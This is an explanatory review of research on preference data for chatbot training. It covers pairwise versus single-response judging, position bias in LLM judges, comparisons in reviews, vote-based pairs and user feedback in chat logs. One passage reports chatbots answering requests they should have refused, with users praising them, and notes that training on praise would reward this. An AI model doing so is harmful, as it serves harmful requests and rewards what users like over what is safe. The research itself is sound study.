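# Response pairs as feedback: how people comment online and how position bias affects LLM judges

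## The argument against response pairs and the terms it needs

A language model is a program that continues text, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model that developers have trained further to give useful replies. Much of that further training depends on preference data, which records which reply to a message a person liked better. Each record usually contains a prompt (the user's message and any conversation before it), two responses and the person's choice between them. A pairwise comparison is a judgment of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. In single-response scoring, a judge instead looks at one response by itself and gives it a number or answers a yes/no question about it. People also leave textual feedback all over the internet, meaning comments in ordinary language on what is good or bad about something.

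For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic paid crowdworkers to chat with a model. At each of the model's turns, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more helpful and honest one, which continued the conversation. Workers could also mark how strongly they preferred their choice. Bai and colleagues dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so the data don't distinguish weaker preferences from stronger ones. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how labellers for OpenAI's InstructGPT models ranked four to nine responses at a time. Each ranking was then split into pairs, giving six pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. The labellers agreed with one another about 73%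 of the time.

Each choice gives little information. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on this kind of training, Lambert points out that the chosen response is better only in comparison with the other one. Both responses may be right, or both may be wrong.

### From choices to scores

In the classic method, developers use the choices to train a reward model, which is a model that gives responses scores, and then train the chatbot to write responses that score highly. The link between choices and scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

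P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and σ turns the difference between them into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, A should win about 73% of the time; a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that these probabilities fit people's choices. The penalty for each pair is −log σ(winner's score − loser's score). With scores of 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if they chose B.

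Chess ratings work in the same way. The gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one will beat the other, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Bai and colleagues equate one point of reward-model score with about 174 Elo points.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73% as 2 and 1. Every comparison in the data is between two responses to the same prompt. We could therefore add 100 to the score of every answer to a question about tax law, leave the scores for a request for a poem unchanged, and fit the choices equally well. This means we can't tell from the choices whether a tax answer at 102 is better than a poem at 3. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the example responses their labellers had written averaged zero, but one shift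 for the whole model cannot set the level for each prompt separately.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to interpret a score by itself, but it matters less in training. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training algorithm, compares each response's score with the average for other responses to the same prompt, so the unknown shift cancels.

### Three uses of pairs

A Bradley–Terry reward model learns from pairs but scores one response at a time. This is easy to miss because "pairwise" can refer to people labelling training data, as above, or to either of two arrangements in which a language model compares responses.

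One of these is the LLM judge, a language model that developers prompt or train to evaluate other models' outputs, often to find out which of several finished systems is best. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a pairwise version, in which the judge gets a question and two answers and names the better one or declares a tie, and a version that grades a single answer. The paper notes drawbacks in both. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of systems, from 45 pairs for ten systems to 4,950 for a hundred. Single grades may miss subtle differences between two answers, and they probably change more than pairwise verdicts do when the judge model changes.

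The other is the generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before its verdict and scores responses during a chatbot's training. The one in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reads a conversation and two candidate responses, then describes the strengths and weaknesses of both. It gives each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking score from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). Generative reward models don't have to work on pairs. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, includes one design that scores a single response with a whole number from 1 to 10 and another that shuffles four responses and ranks them together.

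Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour a response because of its place in the prompt rather than its content. The usual test is an order swap, in which the model judges the same pair twice, with the responses in reverse order the second time. Position consistency is the share of pairs for which the same response wins in both orders. Some researchers build the order swap into their accuracy figures. *ConsistRM* (2026), for example, gives a generative reward model no credit for a pair unless its two verdicts agree.

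A Bradley–Terry reward model scores each response separately, so the order of a pair cannot affect its scores directly. Order can affect them only if it influenced the people or the model that labelled the training data.

### The case for judging responses singly

In September 2025, a team at NVIDIA proposed training reward models without response pairs (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025). Their method, *RLBFF* ("reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback"), starts from comments that people have written about responses. From each comment they extract principles, which are named qualities such as clarity or accuracy of information, and record yes or no for whether the response has each quality. They then train a reward model to predict that yes or no for one response and one principle at a time.

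The score is the log-probability of "Yes" minus the log-probability of "No". A model that puts 90% on "Yes" and 10% on "No" gives a score of about 2.2, and an even split gives zero. This score can be interpreted on its own, whereas a Bradley–Terry score, such as the −14.5 that Wang and colleagues use as an example, can be interpreted only alongside the scores of other responses to the same prompt. This argument is about legibility, and it would hold even if people compared things constantly and judges had no position bias.

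Wang and colleagues argue only briefly against response pairs as such, and they give two reasons. The first is that pairs are "unnatural for most settings where people provide textual feedback online". Someone who reviews a restaurant or a product mostly discusses that restaurant or product. They allow that reviewers make implicit comparisons, as when one says a place has the best Thai food in town, but they say that explicit comparisons of one restaurant with another are much rarer, citing a 2020 study of Yelp restaurant reviews by Daniel Keller and Maria Kostromitina. The second reason is that response pairs are prone to position bias, for which they cite Zheng and colleagues.

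The first premise concerns people who write of their own accord, and it has no obvious bearing on whether an LLM judge should see one answer or two. The second premise rests on tests of LLM judges. Zheng and colleagues mention that other researchers have found position bias in human decisions, but their own measurements don't show how crowdworkers behave when they see two replies on a screen. Wang and colleagues add one observation about the third use of pairs, which is that a generative reward model did worse when the better response came second.

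NVIDIA has kept using pairs since then. *Nemotron 3 Nano* came out three months later, and its developers addressed position bias by adding a copy of each training example with the two responses swapped. The generative reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) compares every pair of the chatbot's responses to a prompt. The reward model for the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra also takes two responses, but it accepts principles from the user as well, according to the model card that FriendliAI reproduces. NVIDIA's technical report lists it as the reward model used in Ultra's training from human feedback. This shows that Wang and colleagues' two ideas are separable, because a model can judge by named principles and still compare responses. It doesn't refute their argument, since a company can have many reasons to keep a working method.

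### Why pairs became standard

The main complaint about numerical scores is that people use scales differently. Suppose a generous rater would give response A a 4 and response B a 3, while a strict rater would give them 3 and 2. If the strict rater scores only A and the generous one scores only B, both responses get a 3, even though both raters would prefer A. Asking raters to choose between A and B avoids this problem.

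Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players from human choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They say that people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when giving absolute scores, but they report this from experience, without figures. They also measured how well a reward model learned from each kind of label, using a program that knew the true reward in place of the human. Comparisons worked much better for the robots, but neither kind of label was consistently better for the Atari games. Because a program gave the labels, these results don't show how hard the two tasks are for people.

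Other fields had reached similar views. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) recommends pairs as a simple task that suits untrained participants and avoids calibration problems. It describes an image study that needed eight further experiments to put the scores from seven sessions on one scale. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), on the evaluation of dialogue systems, argues that a Likert score (a rating on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5) requires the rater to hold one standard from the first item to the last, whereas a choice requires only comparing two items. Two researchers who chose between 400 pairs of dialogues for that paper agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They were specialists, though, and ordinary users might agree less closely.

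In a more direct test, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, both by choosing between them and by scoring them from 1 to 5. Five experts judged each of three kinds of painting. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.795 with choices and 0.697 with scores. It was still higher with choices when the researchers equalised the number of judgments. But choices alone produced a ranking in arbitrary units, so a landscape could not be compared with a figure painting, just as a Bradley–Terry reward model cannot compare responses to different prompts. The researchers solved this problem with ratings, using as fixed points the paintings whose scores the experts agreed on.

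Wang and colleagues accept the complaint that one person's 3 on a scale may be another's 4, and they use yes/no questions instead. (They credit the finding partly to Ouyang and colleagues, who use 1–7 ratings to evaluate finished models and report no such problem in their main text.) The remedy is sensible but partial, because it reduces the boundaries that two people can draw in different places from four on a five-point scale to one, and people can still disagree about that one, such as where "concise" begins.

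The people who made pairs standard also saw room for other kinds of feedback. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that comparisons are not necessarily the most efficient signal and suggested that labellers could edit responses or write critiques instead. Lambert calls pairwise comparison "a convention, not a law" in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook.

### What would count against pairs

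"Unnatural" could mean that explicit comparisons are rare, that they are hard to make, or that they mislead about what people value.

We can measure how rare comparisons are by counting them in reviews, forum posts and chat logs. The count needs a rule for cases like "the best Thai food in town", which ranks one restaurant above all its rivals without naming any. It also has to allow for whether people had anything to compare. A diner has usually just eaten one dinner, and a chatbot user usually has one reply on the screen, so they may not mention alternatives simply because they had none. If comparisons do turn out to be rare, developers will have trouble collecting pairs from what people already write, but that is not evidence about the quality of the choices paid labellers make when shown two responses.

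Showing that comparing is hard would require experiments in which the same people do both tasks and researchers measure how long they take, whether they give the same answer again later and how much they agree with each other. The evidence from paintings tends to count against this claim. Long written answers might be different, since a labeller has to keep the first in mind while reading the second, but that would need its own test.

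The third meaning would be the most damaging to pairs, but showing that comparisons are rare or difficult doesn't establish it. Labellers could choose quickly, agree with each other, and still reward the wrong thing. For instance, seeing two responses side by side might draw attention to a difference in length or formatting that no one reading either response alone would care about. To detect this, researchers need a standard independent of both choices and scores, such as whether the answer was correct or whether the user completed the task. If people's choices only disagree with their scores, either could be wrong.

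A judge has position bias if its verdicts change when the order of the responses is swapped, and those changes favour one position more often than the other. Changed verdicts alone are not enough, because any judge will sometimes flip between two responses of nearly equal quality. Zheng and colleagues tested such pairs, using two answers that the same model had written to the same question. How much the bias matters depends on the quality gap, meaning how much better one response is than the other, and on whether the bias occurs in the use at issue. A finding about LLM judges does not by itself transfer to human labellers.

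There are also remedies for position bias. Zheng and colleagues run the judge in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times, with a tie otherwise. This doubles the number of calls to the judge. Randomising the order needs no extra calls and evens out the bias over many comparisons, but any single verdict is as unreliable as before. Scoring one response at a time avoids position bias, but the judge can be too lenient, or give the same 8 out of 10 to two answers that a side-by-side reading would separate. The second premise favours single responses only where these errors are smaller than the bias that remains after the remedies.

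## How often reviews and forum posts compare two things

Wang and colleagues claim that people rarely compare one restaurant with another, and cite only Keller and Kostromitina's *Characterizing non-chain restaurants' Yelp star-ratings* (2020) as support. Keller and Kostromitina analysed 54,000 Yelp reviews to find out how the text of a review relates to its number of stars.

*His lack of a mask ruined everything* (Kostromitina, Keller and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up on reviews from the pandemic, used Multiple Correspondence Analysis. This method maps the words in a set of reviews, placing words close together if they tend to occur in the same reviews. Researchers can then find the average position of the reviews with each star rating and see which words lie nearby. This procedure doesn't count comparisons between restaurants. It might pick out the word "better", but a reviewer who writes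 it could mean better than the place next door, better than last time or better than expected.

The study supports the premise indirectly. Kostromitina and colleagues cite it as one of several in which customers' evaluations depended on service, food, the place and the overall experience, all aspects of the restaurant under review. But these topics don't show how often people compare, because someone who writes that the noodles are better than the ones across the street is still writing about food.

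The site's design may also affect how often reviewers compare restaurants. Kostromitina and colleagues, citing earlier research, say that reviewers use the text to justify their star rating. On Yelp, that rating is for one restaurant, and the reviewer writes on that restaurant's page. If the review discusses only that restaurant, the reason may be that people find comparing unnatural, or only that Yelp asked them about one restaurant.

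### Counting comparative sentences

*Identifying Comparative Sentences in Text Documents* (2006) includes a count of sentences that make comparisons. Jindal and Liu needed correctly labelled sentences to train and test a program that finds comparisons in text, so four people labelled 5,890 sentences by hand and resolved their disagreements through discussion.

| Type of text | Sentences | Comparative sentences | Share |
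|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews of electronics | 3,165 | 308 | 9.7% |
| Forum discussions | 1,017 | 257 | 25.3% |
| News articles | 1,708 | 340 | 19.9% |

About one in ten sentences in the product reviews makes a comparison. Sentences that say one named thing is better than another, as a preference label does, must be rarer, because Jindal and Liu count any sentence that expresses a relation based on similarities or differences between two or more objects. That includes superlatives, so "the best Thai food in town", which Wang and colleagues call an implicit comparison, would count. It also includes statements that two things are equally good, and comparisons of a product with its own earlier version. Some of the sentences don't say which thing is better. Jindal and Liu's examples include "Camera X has 2 MP, whereas camera Y has 5 MP" and a sentence saying that one car is two feet longer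 than another. They don't report how many sentences fall into each category, so 9.7% is an upper limit on the share of sentences in these reviews that explicitly say one thing is better than another, and the true share could be far lower.

The forum figure is weak evidence against Wang and colleagues because Jindal and Liu collected discussions on topics that invite comparison, such as Intel vs AMD, Coke vs Pepsi and Microsoft vs Google. Surprisingly, three quarters of the sentences in these discussions still contained no comparison, even under the broad definition. The news articles have a similar problem, since one of their topics was soccer vs football.

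These figures are shares of sentences. A review usually has several sentences, so the share of reviews with at least one comparison will be higher. If every sentence had an independent 9.7% chance of being comparative, a five-sentence review would contain a comparison about 40% of the time. Real comparisons probably cluster, because a reviewer who mentions a rival camera often spends a few sentences on it, and this would lower that figure. "One sentence in ten" and "one review in ten" are different findings, though people have confused them, as discussed below.

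We could try to get a better estimate by searching millions of reviews for words like "better" and "than", but simple keyword searches make many errors. When Jindal and Liu flagged every sentence with a comparative or superlative adjective or adverb, they caught only 64% of the comparative sentences, and more than half of the flagged sentences were not comparisons. Such a search wrongly flags "I cannot agree with you more" and misses "Coffee is expensive, but Tea is cheap", which makes a comparison without a comparative word. A longer list of 83 keywords and phrases found 94% of the comparisons, but only 32% of the sentences it flagged were comparisons. Their best program, which learned patterns of word order around the keywords, found 81% of the comparisons, and 79% of the sentences it flagged were comparisons.

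People also find it hard to decide whether a sentence contains a comparison. *A Corpus of Comparisons in Product Reviews* (Kessler and Kuhn, 2014) labels 2,108 comparisons in 1,707 sentences from English camera reviews, marking the two things in each comparison, the aspect (such as picture quality) and the word that expresses the comparison. The trained annotators labelled these details consistently once they had decided that a sentence contained a comparison, but they found that initial decision difficult. Any estimate of how often comparisons occur depends entirely on that decision. Jindal and Liu's labellers reached agreement by discussion, so their single figure for each type of text doesn't show how much they disagreed beforehand. I would therefore read 9.7% as roughly a tenth, under a generous definition.

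### Reviews that name a rival product

A narrower definition gives a lower figure. A 2023 study by Min Zhang, Yuzhuo Li and others examined how comparative reviews affect sales, using 58,481 reviews of 60 mobile phones on a Chinese marketplace. Ariyh's *Encourage comparisons in your reviews* summarises the study for marketers. As background, the study cites a figure of 10% from Jindal and Liu, who counted sentences rather than reviews. Another newsletter, Today in Digital's *84% of Readers Prefer This Newsletter to That Other One*, mistakenly reports that the study itself found comparisons in only about 10% of reviews.

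The researchers' own count was 2,097 comparative reviews, or 3.6% of the total. They first picked out the reviews that name at least two different products. Only 2,279 did, so the comparative share could not have exceeded 3.9%. They then labelled a tenth of these reviews sentence by sentence and trained a program to sort the rest.

This is much closer to what Wang and colleagues mean by explicitly comparing A with B, and it is good evidence for their claim. But it may not generalise well. The rule about names excludes anyone who wrote "much better than my old phone" without naming the phone, and the reviews average only 42.5 Chinese characters, which leaves little room to mention a second product.

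The few comparative reviews did seem to influence buyers. The researchers followed each phone's daily sales for 30 days and adjusted for price, promotions and differences between phones and between days. On a common scale, positive comparative reviews had an effect of 0.062 on sales, against 0.049 for ordinary positive reviews. Negative comparative reviews reduced sales less than ordinary negative ones (−0.030 against −0.064), perhaps because a screen that is worse than another phone's might still be good. The evidence is not very strong, since the overall effect of comparative reviews was significant only at the 10% level. But in an experiment, 300 people each read one invented laptop review, and those who read a comparative version were also more willing to buy the laptop than those who read an ordinary version.

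Even rare comparisons can therefore matter to the people who read them, though a review can persuade buyers and still be wrong.

The researchers also say that most of the positive comparative reviews in the study came from people who had used both products. *Analyzing Product Comparisons on Discussion Boards* (Feldman, Fresko and colleagues, 2014), which looks at how people discuss sedans, says that users "often compare different products, stating which they like better and why". "Often" is not a rate, but the claim is easy to believe, and the same explanation fits, since someone about to spend a lot of money on a car will usually have looked at several. This fits the idea that diners seldom compare because they have only one meal to describe, not because they find comparing strange.

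### Pairs made from votes

The best counter-argument to Wang and colleagues comes from votes rather than from what people write. On Reddit, Quora and the StackExchange sites, many people answer the same question and others vote the answers up or down. These votes rank the responses to one prompt without anyone having to hire labellers.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, turned these votes into preference data on a very large scale. (They work at Alibaba's Qwen group and Fudan University and are a different team from the Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA.) The procedure is simple:

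1. Treat the question as the prompt and the answers as the responses.
2. Subtract each answer's downvotes from its upvotes. On StackExchange, add one vote if the person who asked the question accepted the answer.
3. Pick two answers at random that have different totals, and label the one with the higher total as the preferred response.

They then trained reward models on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula, as if a person had looked at both answers and chosen one.

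In one example, someone asks whether every continuous function from the rational numbers to the rational numbers can be extended to a continuous function on the real numbers. The preferred answer, with 16 votes, gives a counterexample. The "rejected" answer, with 6 votes, states the condition under which an extension does exist. Both are correct and readers liked both, so the label shows only which one got more votes.

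This is why votes are a weaker counterexample than they first appear. A person who upvotes an answer is giving feedback on that answer alone, and can upvote the others too or ignore them. The people who upvoted the answer with the counterexample may be different from those who upvoted the one with the general condition, and few may have read both. A researcher makes the comparison later by subtracting one total from the other. The asker's decision to accept an answer is the closest thing to a real choice, but this procedure gives it the same weight as a single upvote. Voters can see the other answers on the page, so some surely do compare them, but the data don't show which voters did.

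The example also shows that developers can collect feedback on single answers and pair them afterwards, without asking anyone to compare them. Pairing answers to the same question helps because raw vote totals aren't comparable across questions. Eight votes on a quiet forum may mean more than eleven on a busy one, but two answers to the same question draw on the same audience. Pairs solve the problem of generous and strict raters in a similar way. Vote counts within a pair still aren't fully comparable, because an answer posted a day earlier has had longer to collect votes, and sites that show popular answers first may help the leaders stay ahead.

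Most StackExchange questions can't be used to form response pairs, because a pair needs two replies with different upvote totals. The majority of posts have only one reply, and many replies have no upvotes. The WorldPM team had to discard a large part of the data, which still left about 15 million pairs. NVIDIA's collection of written feedback, from which Wang and colleagues extracted their principles, has 40,821 prompts with two responses each.

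### What the votes taught the reward models

How useful the votes were for training depended on the site. The WorldPM team trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each source and tested how well it predicted choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two chatbots a question and pick the better answer. Random guessing would be right half the time. The model trained on StackExchange was right 62.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for Quora and 55.1% for Reddit. An existing reward model used as a reference also scored 60.2%.

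This may be partly because people upvote comments for different reasons. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA say that the top comment on some parts of Reddit is the funniest one, whereas on StackExchange's mathematics site it tends to be the most correct. They argue from this that feedback should state the principle it is based on. The WorldPM results fit that argument, although the WorldPM team didn't test whether humour made Reddit's votes less useful.

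A larger lead in votes did not reliably make a better training example. The team sorted pairs by the difference in votes and trained a model on each group. The model trained on pairs separated by one or two votes scored 63.1% on the Chatbot Arena choices, and the model trained on pairs separated by eleven or more scored 62.5%. The first model did worse on RewardBench, a general test of reward models (79.9% against 85.2%), but better on another test, RM-Bench (75.2% against 71.1%). If vote totals were a good measure of the quality gap, we would expect pairs with a big lead to have cleaner labels and teach the model more. Perhaps a big lead mostly shows that many people visited the page.

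As models of up to 72 billion parameters were trained on more of the 15 million StackExchange pairs, they became steadily better at spotting answers that were off topic or contained planted errors. The largest model also improved steadily on questions with a known correct answer, in areas such as mathematics and coding, while the smallest did not improve on any of them. But the additional pairs did not make the models better at predicting which of two responses people or GPT-4 would prefer when no answer was objectively correct.

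The votes were still useful as preparation for training on ordinary preference data. The team trained the 72-billion-parameter model on about 7,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2, a dataset labelled by trained annotators. Training on votes first raised its accuracy from 69.7% to 76.6% on pairs of mathematics answers and from 62.2% to 65.5% on Chatbot Arena choices. With about 800,000 comparisons instead of 7,000, the gain on Chatbot Arena choices shrank to less than one percentage point.

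So pairs drawn from unprompted behaviour can train good reward models. In its conclusion, the WorldPM team urges developers to rely less on "conscious labeling" and more on "natural alignment with human choices". NVIDIA's feedback is text about single responses, as Wang and colleagues recommend, but by that standard it is less natural than WorldPM's data. More than 7,000 annotators wrote it for a dataset, not unprompted as people write Yelp reviews, and every comment begins with a set phrase about how helpful the response is.

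### Whether comparing misleads people

A few cases in the WorldPM paper might seem to show that people judge badly when they see two responses together. One Chatbot Arena user asked for a response that would prove or disprove that if a divides b and c divides d, then a + c divides b + d. The statement is false, since 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 doesn't divide 13. One response gave this counterexample, but the user chose the other, which offered a faulty proof that the statement is true. The reward model trained on votes scored the correct answer higher. In another case, a user asked for a short script and chose code that could not work over code that did.

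The team suspects that such choices often reward style. It finds that correcting for length and formatting changes the Chatbot Arena results considerably but barely changes the HelpSteer2 results. Length can't explain every choice, though, because the user chose the shorter response in both of these cases. The team picked the cases as illustrations, so we can't use them to estimate how common such mistakes are.

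Even a complete count of the mistakes would not show whether comparison caused them. The user who chose the faulty proof may have been misled by seeing it next to a longer and more tedious answer. Or they may have been unable to check the mathematics, in which case they might have given the same proof full marks on its own. Researchers can use reviews and votes to measure how often people compare things unprompted, but to separate these two explanations, they have to show people the same response both alone and beside another.

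## What users write to chatbots as feedback

Chat logs are more direct evidence of how people comment on a chatbot's responses than restaurant and product reviews, because users often react to a response in their next message. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) examined the first 300 conversations with more than one exchange in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 language models. One author read the conversations and excluded those that were offensive or not in English, which left 223. Of these, 77 contained feedback, with 101 pieces in total.

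Most chatbots also have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but few people press them. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites earlier work putting the share at 1–3% of users. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of 372 users of a programming assistant called Cider Chat, the buttons produced far less data than follow-up messages did.

### Five kinds of comment

Don-Yehiya and colleagues sorted the 101 pieces into five categories.

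| Kind of feedback | Typical wording | Pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asking for clarification | "Was it like that?" | 24 |
| Correcting the response | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Pointing out an error | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praise | "Thank you!" | 9 |

A user who rephrases asks for the same thing again, as if the conversation were starting over. This suggests that the response failed but doesn't show how. A correction is the most useful kind of feedback for a developer because it gives both the fault and the remedy. Someone who only points out an error leaves the developer to work out what would have been right. A user who requests clarification wants something they expected the response to include. Don-Yehiya and colleagues treat this as mild criticism, since the response was at least heading in the right direction. They think praise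 is so rare because users gain nothing by thanking a chatbot, whereas correcting it may get them a better answer.

All five kinds of feedback are about the response just given. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA would predict this, but it is partly true by definition, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues counted only remarks that refer to the model's last response. If a user complained that another chatbot had done better, the complaint might count as pointing out an error, but the label wouldn't record the comparison.

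*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides a better test because one of its categories is for users who think the quality is worse than they have had from other tools. It has nine categories of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction, which four experts applied to 50 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats with ChatGPT. The other reasons for dissatisfaction add up to 100%, so the experts found no cases of users comparing the quality unfavorably with other tools. Half of the cases of dissatisfaction were requests to revise the response, and 19% were factual errors.

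Comparisons with the chatbot's own earlier attempts seem to be more common. About 18% of the satisfaction labels were "getting there", meaning the user said the response was improving or had merit but wasn't fully satisfied. Saying that a response is improving implies a comparison with an earlier one. This fits the pattern in product reviews, where people make comparisons when they have more than one product to discuss. The 18% figure is imprecise because it comes from only fifty conversations.

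### Why estimates of the amount differ

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had a language model search the whole collection of a million chats for feedback. In the 334,319 chats that went beyond one exchange, it marked 173,859 pieces as feedback, but judging by the hand labels, most of them probably were not. In the hand-labelled conversations, the model marked 134 pieces and got 58 right, or 43%. It missed 43 of the 101 real pieces. If it was equally accurate elsewhere, about 75,000 of the 173,859 are genuine.

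Many of the mistakes are debatable. In one chat, a user expressed interest in how the chatbot worked, got a short explanation, and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The model marked this as a request for clarification, but the human annotator thought it was a new question. A second annotator, who relabelled 68 of the conversations, agreed with the first only moderately well on which messages contained feedback (kappa 0.65).

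This uncertainty has a large effect on the totals. We have three estimates for WildChat alone:

- Shi and colleagues, using GPT-4 to find the feedback, report it in 12.8% of conversations with more than one exchange.
- The extraction method of Don-Yehiya and colleagues found it in 485 of the first 1,000 such conversations, or 48.5%.
- Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 conversations by hand and found it in the user's second message in 30 of them. From the fifth message on, 85 of 86 messages contained feedback.

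The first figure is probably too low, because GPT-4 caught only 48% of the messages that expressed dissatisfaction when Shi and colleagues tested it against their experts. The last comes from a small sample of fairly long conversations and depends on a broad definition of feedback. Liu and colleagues count "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as feedback because it implies that the first plot fell short, but someone else could call it the next step in making a plot. Users often react to single responses, but the share who do is uncertain.

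### How WildFeedback turns a comment into a pair

Preference training usually needs two responses to the same prompt, but a comment in a chat log is about only one response. Rephrased requests may provide the second. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that when a user asks for the same thing twice, the log contains two responses to roughly the same request. If the second response is better, the two form a preference pair without anyone having to write one specially.

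But it's risky to assume that the second response is better. Liu and colleagues used a reward model to compare the responses that drew complaints in LMSYS-Chat-1M with the chatbots' next attempts. When the reward model could see the complaint, the second attempt scored higher only 58% of the time. In WildChat, where the chatbots were stronger, it scored higher 74% of the time. These figures cover every kind of complaint, not only rephrasing.

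Shi and colleagues manufacture the better response instead. Their main method has four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the conversation and finds a message in which the user expresses satisfaction or dissatisfaction.
2. GPT-4 summarises what the user seems to want, for example that they prefer concise and direct answers.
3. The conversation up to the response that drew the complaint becomes the prompt, and that response becomes the "dispreferred" one.
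4. GPT-4 writes a new response to the same prompt, with the summary as an instruction and a further instruction to be safe. This becomes the "preferred" one.

The user saw the first response and complained about it. GPT-4 supplied everything else, including the second response and the general statement of what the user wanted. The user never saw the second response, so the claim that they would prefer it is a guess. The guess is reasonable if the user complained that a date was wrong and the second response has the right date, but much weaker if the user wrote only "revise it".

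A second version of the data contains even less from the user. The model that Shi and colleagues want to train writes both responses, one with access to a summary of the user's wishes and one without. The response written without the summary is labeled "dispreferred", although no user has complained about it and it may not have the fault that the original user disliked. For example, if a user told ChatGPT that its answer was too long, the model being trained may have written a short answer even without the summary.

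Shi and colleagues checked 500 of the pairs by asking GPT-4 which response was better. When GPT-4 wasn't shown the user's wishes, it often picked the response that ignored them. When it was given the wishes as a checklist, it favoured the "preferred" response in over 70% of the pairs that GPT-4 had written, but in only about half of those from smaller models. The researchers then discarded the smaller models' pairs that failed this check but kept all of GPT-4's. The check is rough, since GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 57% of these comparisons and the experts agreed with each other on 63%.

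The finished dataset has 20,281 pairs and works reasonably well for training. Shi and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3 on it and another on pairs in which GPT-4 had written both responses and chosen between them, with no user involved. On a test set made from other users' complaints, a GPT-4 judge preferred the first copy 45.5% of the time and the second 38.8%. When the judge had the users' wishes as a checklist, it preferred the first copy 50.8% of the time. Comments on single responses can therefore be turned into useful pairs, which is evidence that the comments contain useful information, but not that users think by comparing responses.

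### Whether the comments help

Liu and colleagues are more doubtful. For responses that had drawn complaints, they had GPT-4o-mini write two replacements, one with the complaint in its prompt and one with only the user's original request. They expected the complaint to help, but the replacement written with it scored higher in only 48% of cases, even when the reward model was given the complaint, and in 19% when the reward model was given only the original request.

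Training also gave mixed results. Liu and colleagues trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on replacement responses from each of the two chat collections. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions with one follow-up each, using the complaints raised the score in three of the four comparisons and left it almost unchanged in the other. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, it lowered the score in all four. For Mistral-7B trained on WildChat, the WildBench score fell from 51.7 to 31.8. One explanation they offer is that a model trained on complaints learns to guess at unspoken wishes, which makes its responses worse when users have already said exactly what they want.

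Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average. When they read some of these conversations, they saw users praising the chatbot for answering requests it should have refused. A developer who trained a model to produce more of whatever users praise would reward some of these answers.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend replied in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026) that the comments are useful and that the usual way of evaluating the results hides their usefulness. To show this, they needed responses with known faults, so they took 500 difficult prompts, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, with answers by OpenAI's o3 model, and had Gemini 3 Flash plant an error in each answer in four different ways. It swapped a cause with its effect, deleted an essential detail, replaced a name or number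 with a wrong one, or reversed a logical condition. In one example, deleting a few words from a database command makes it remove every account instead of only the inactive ones. Gemini also wrote a short complaint about each error in the style of a user typing quickly.

They also collected 1,000 real complaints from public chat logs. They left out complaints that reflected one person's taste, such as one from a user who asks for a pasta recipe and only later says it should be vegan.

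Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B, then revised each faulty response, once with the complaint and once without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read each revision with the complaint and decided whether the revision had fixed the problem. In a separate test, Gemini 3.1 Pro acted as a pairwise judge. It saw the conversation and both revisions, but not the complaint, and chose the better revision or declared a tie.

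| Errors | Revising model | Fixed with complaint | Fixed without | Judge chose the only revision that fixed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Large | 95.6% | 86.3% | 54.6% of 205 cases |
| Planted | Small | 77.9% | 42.7% | 80.9% of 574 cases |
| Real | Large | 89% | 70% | 34% of 215 cases |
| Real | Small | 53% | 26% | 54% of 274 cases |

(The paper is inconsistent about the small model's results on planted errors. The text has the figures above, while the tables have 80.8% and 49.2%. The complaint helps a lot on either version.)

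Even a complaint that said only that the response was wrong raised the fix rate by about 3 percentage points for the large model and 10 for the small one.

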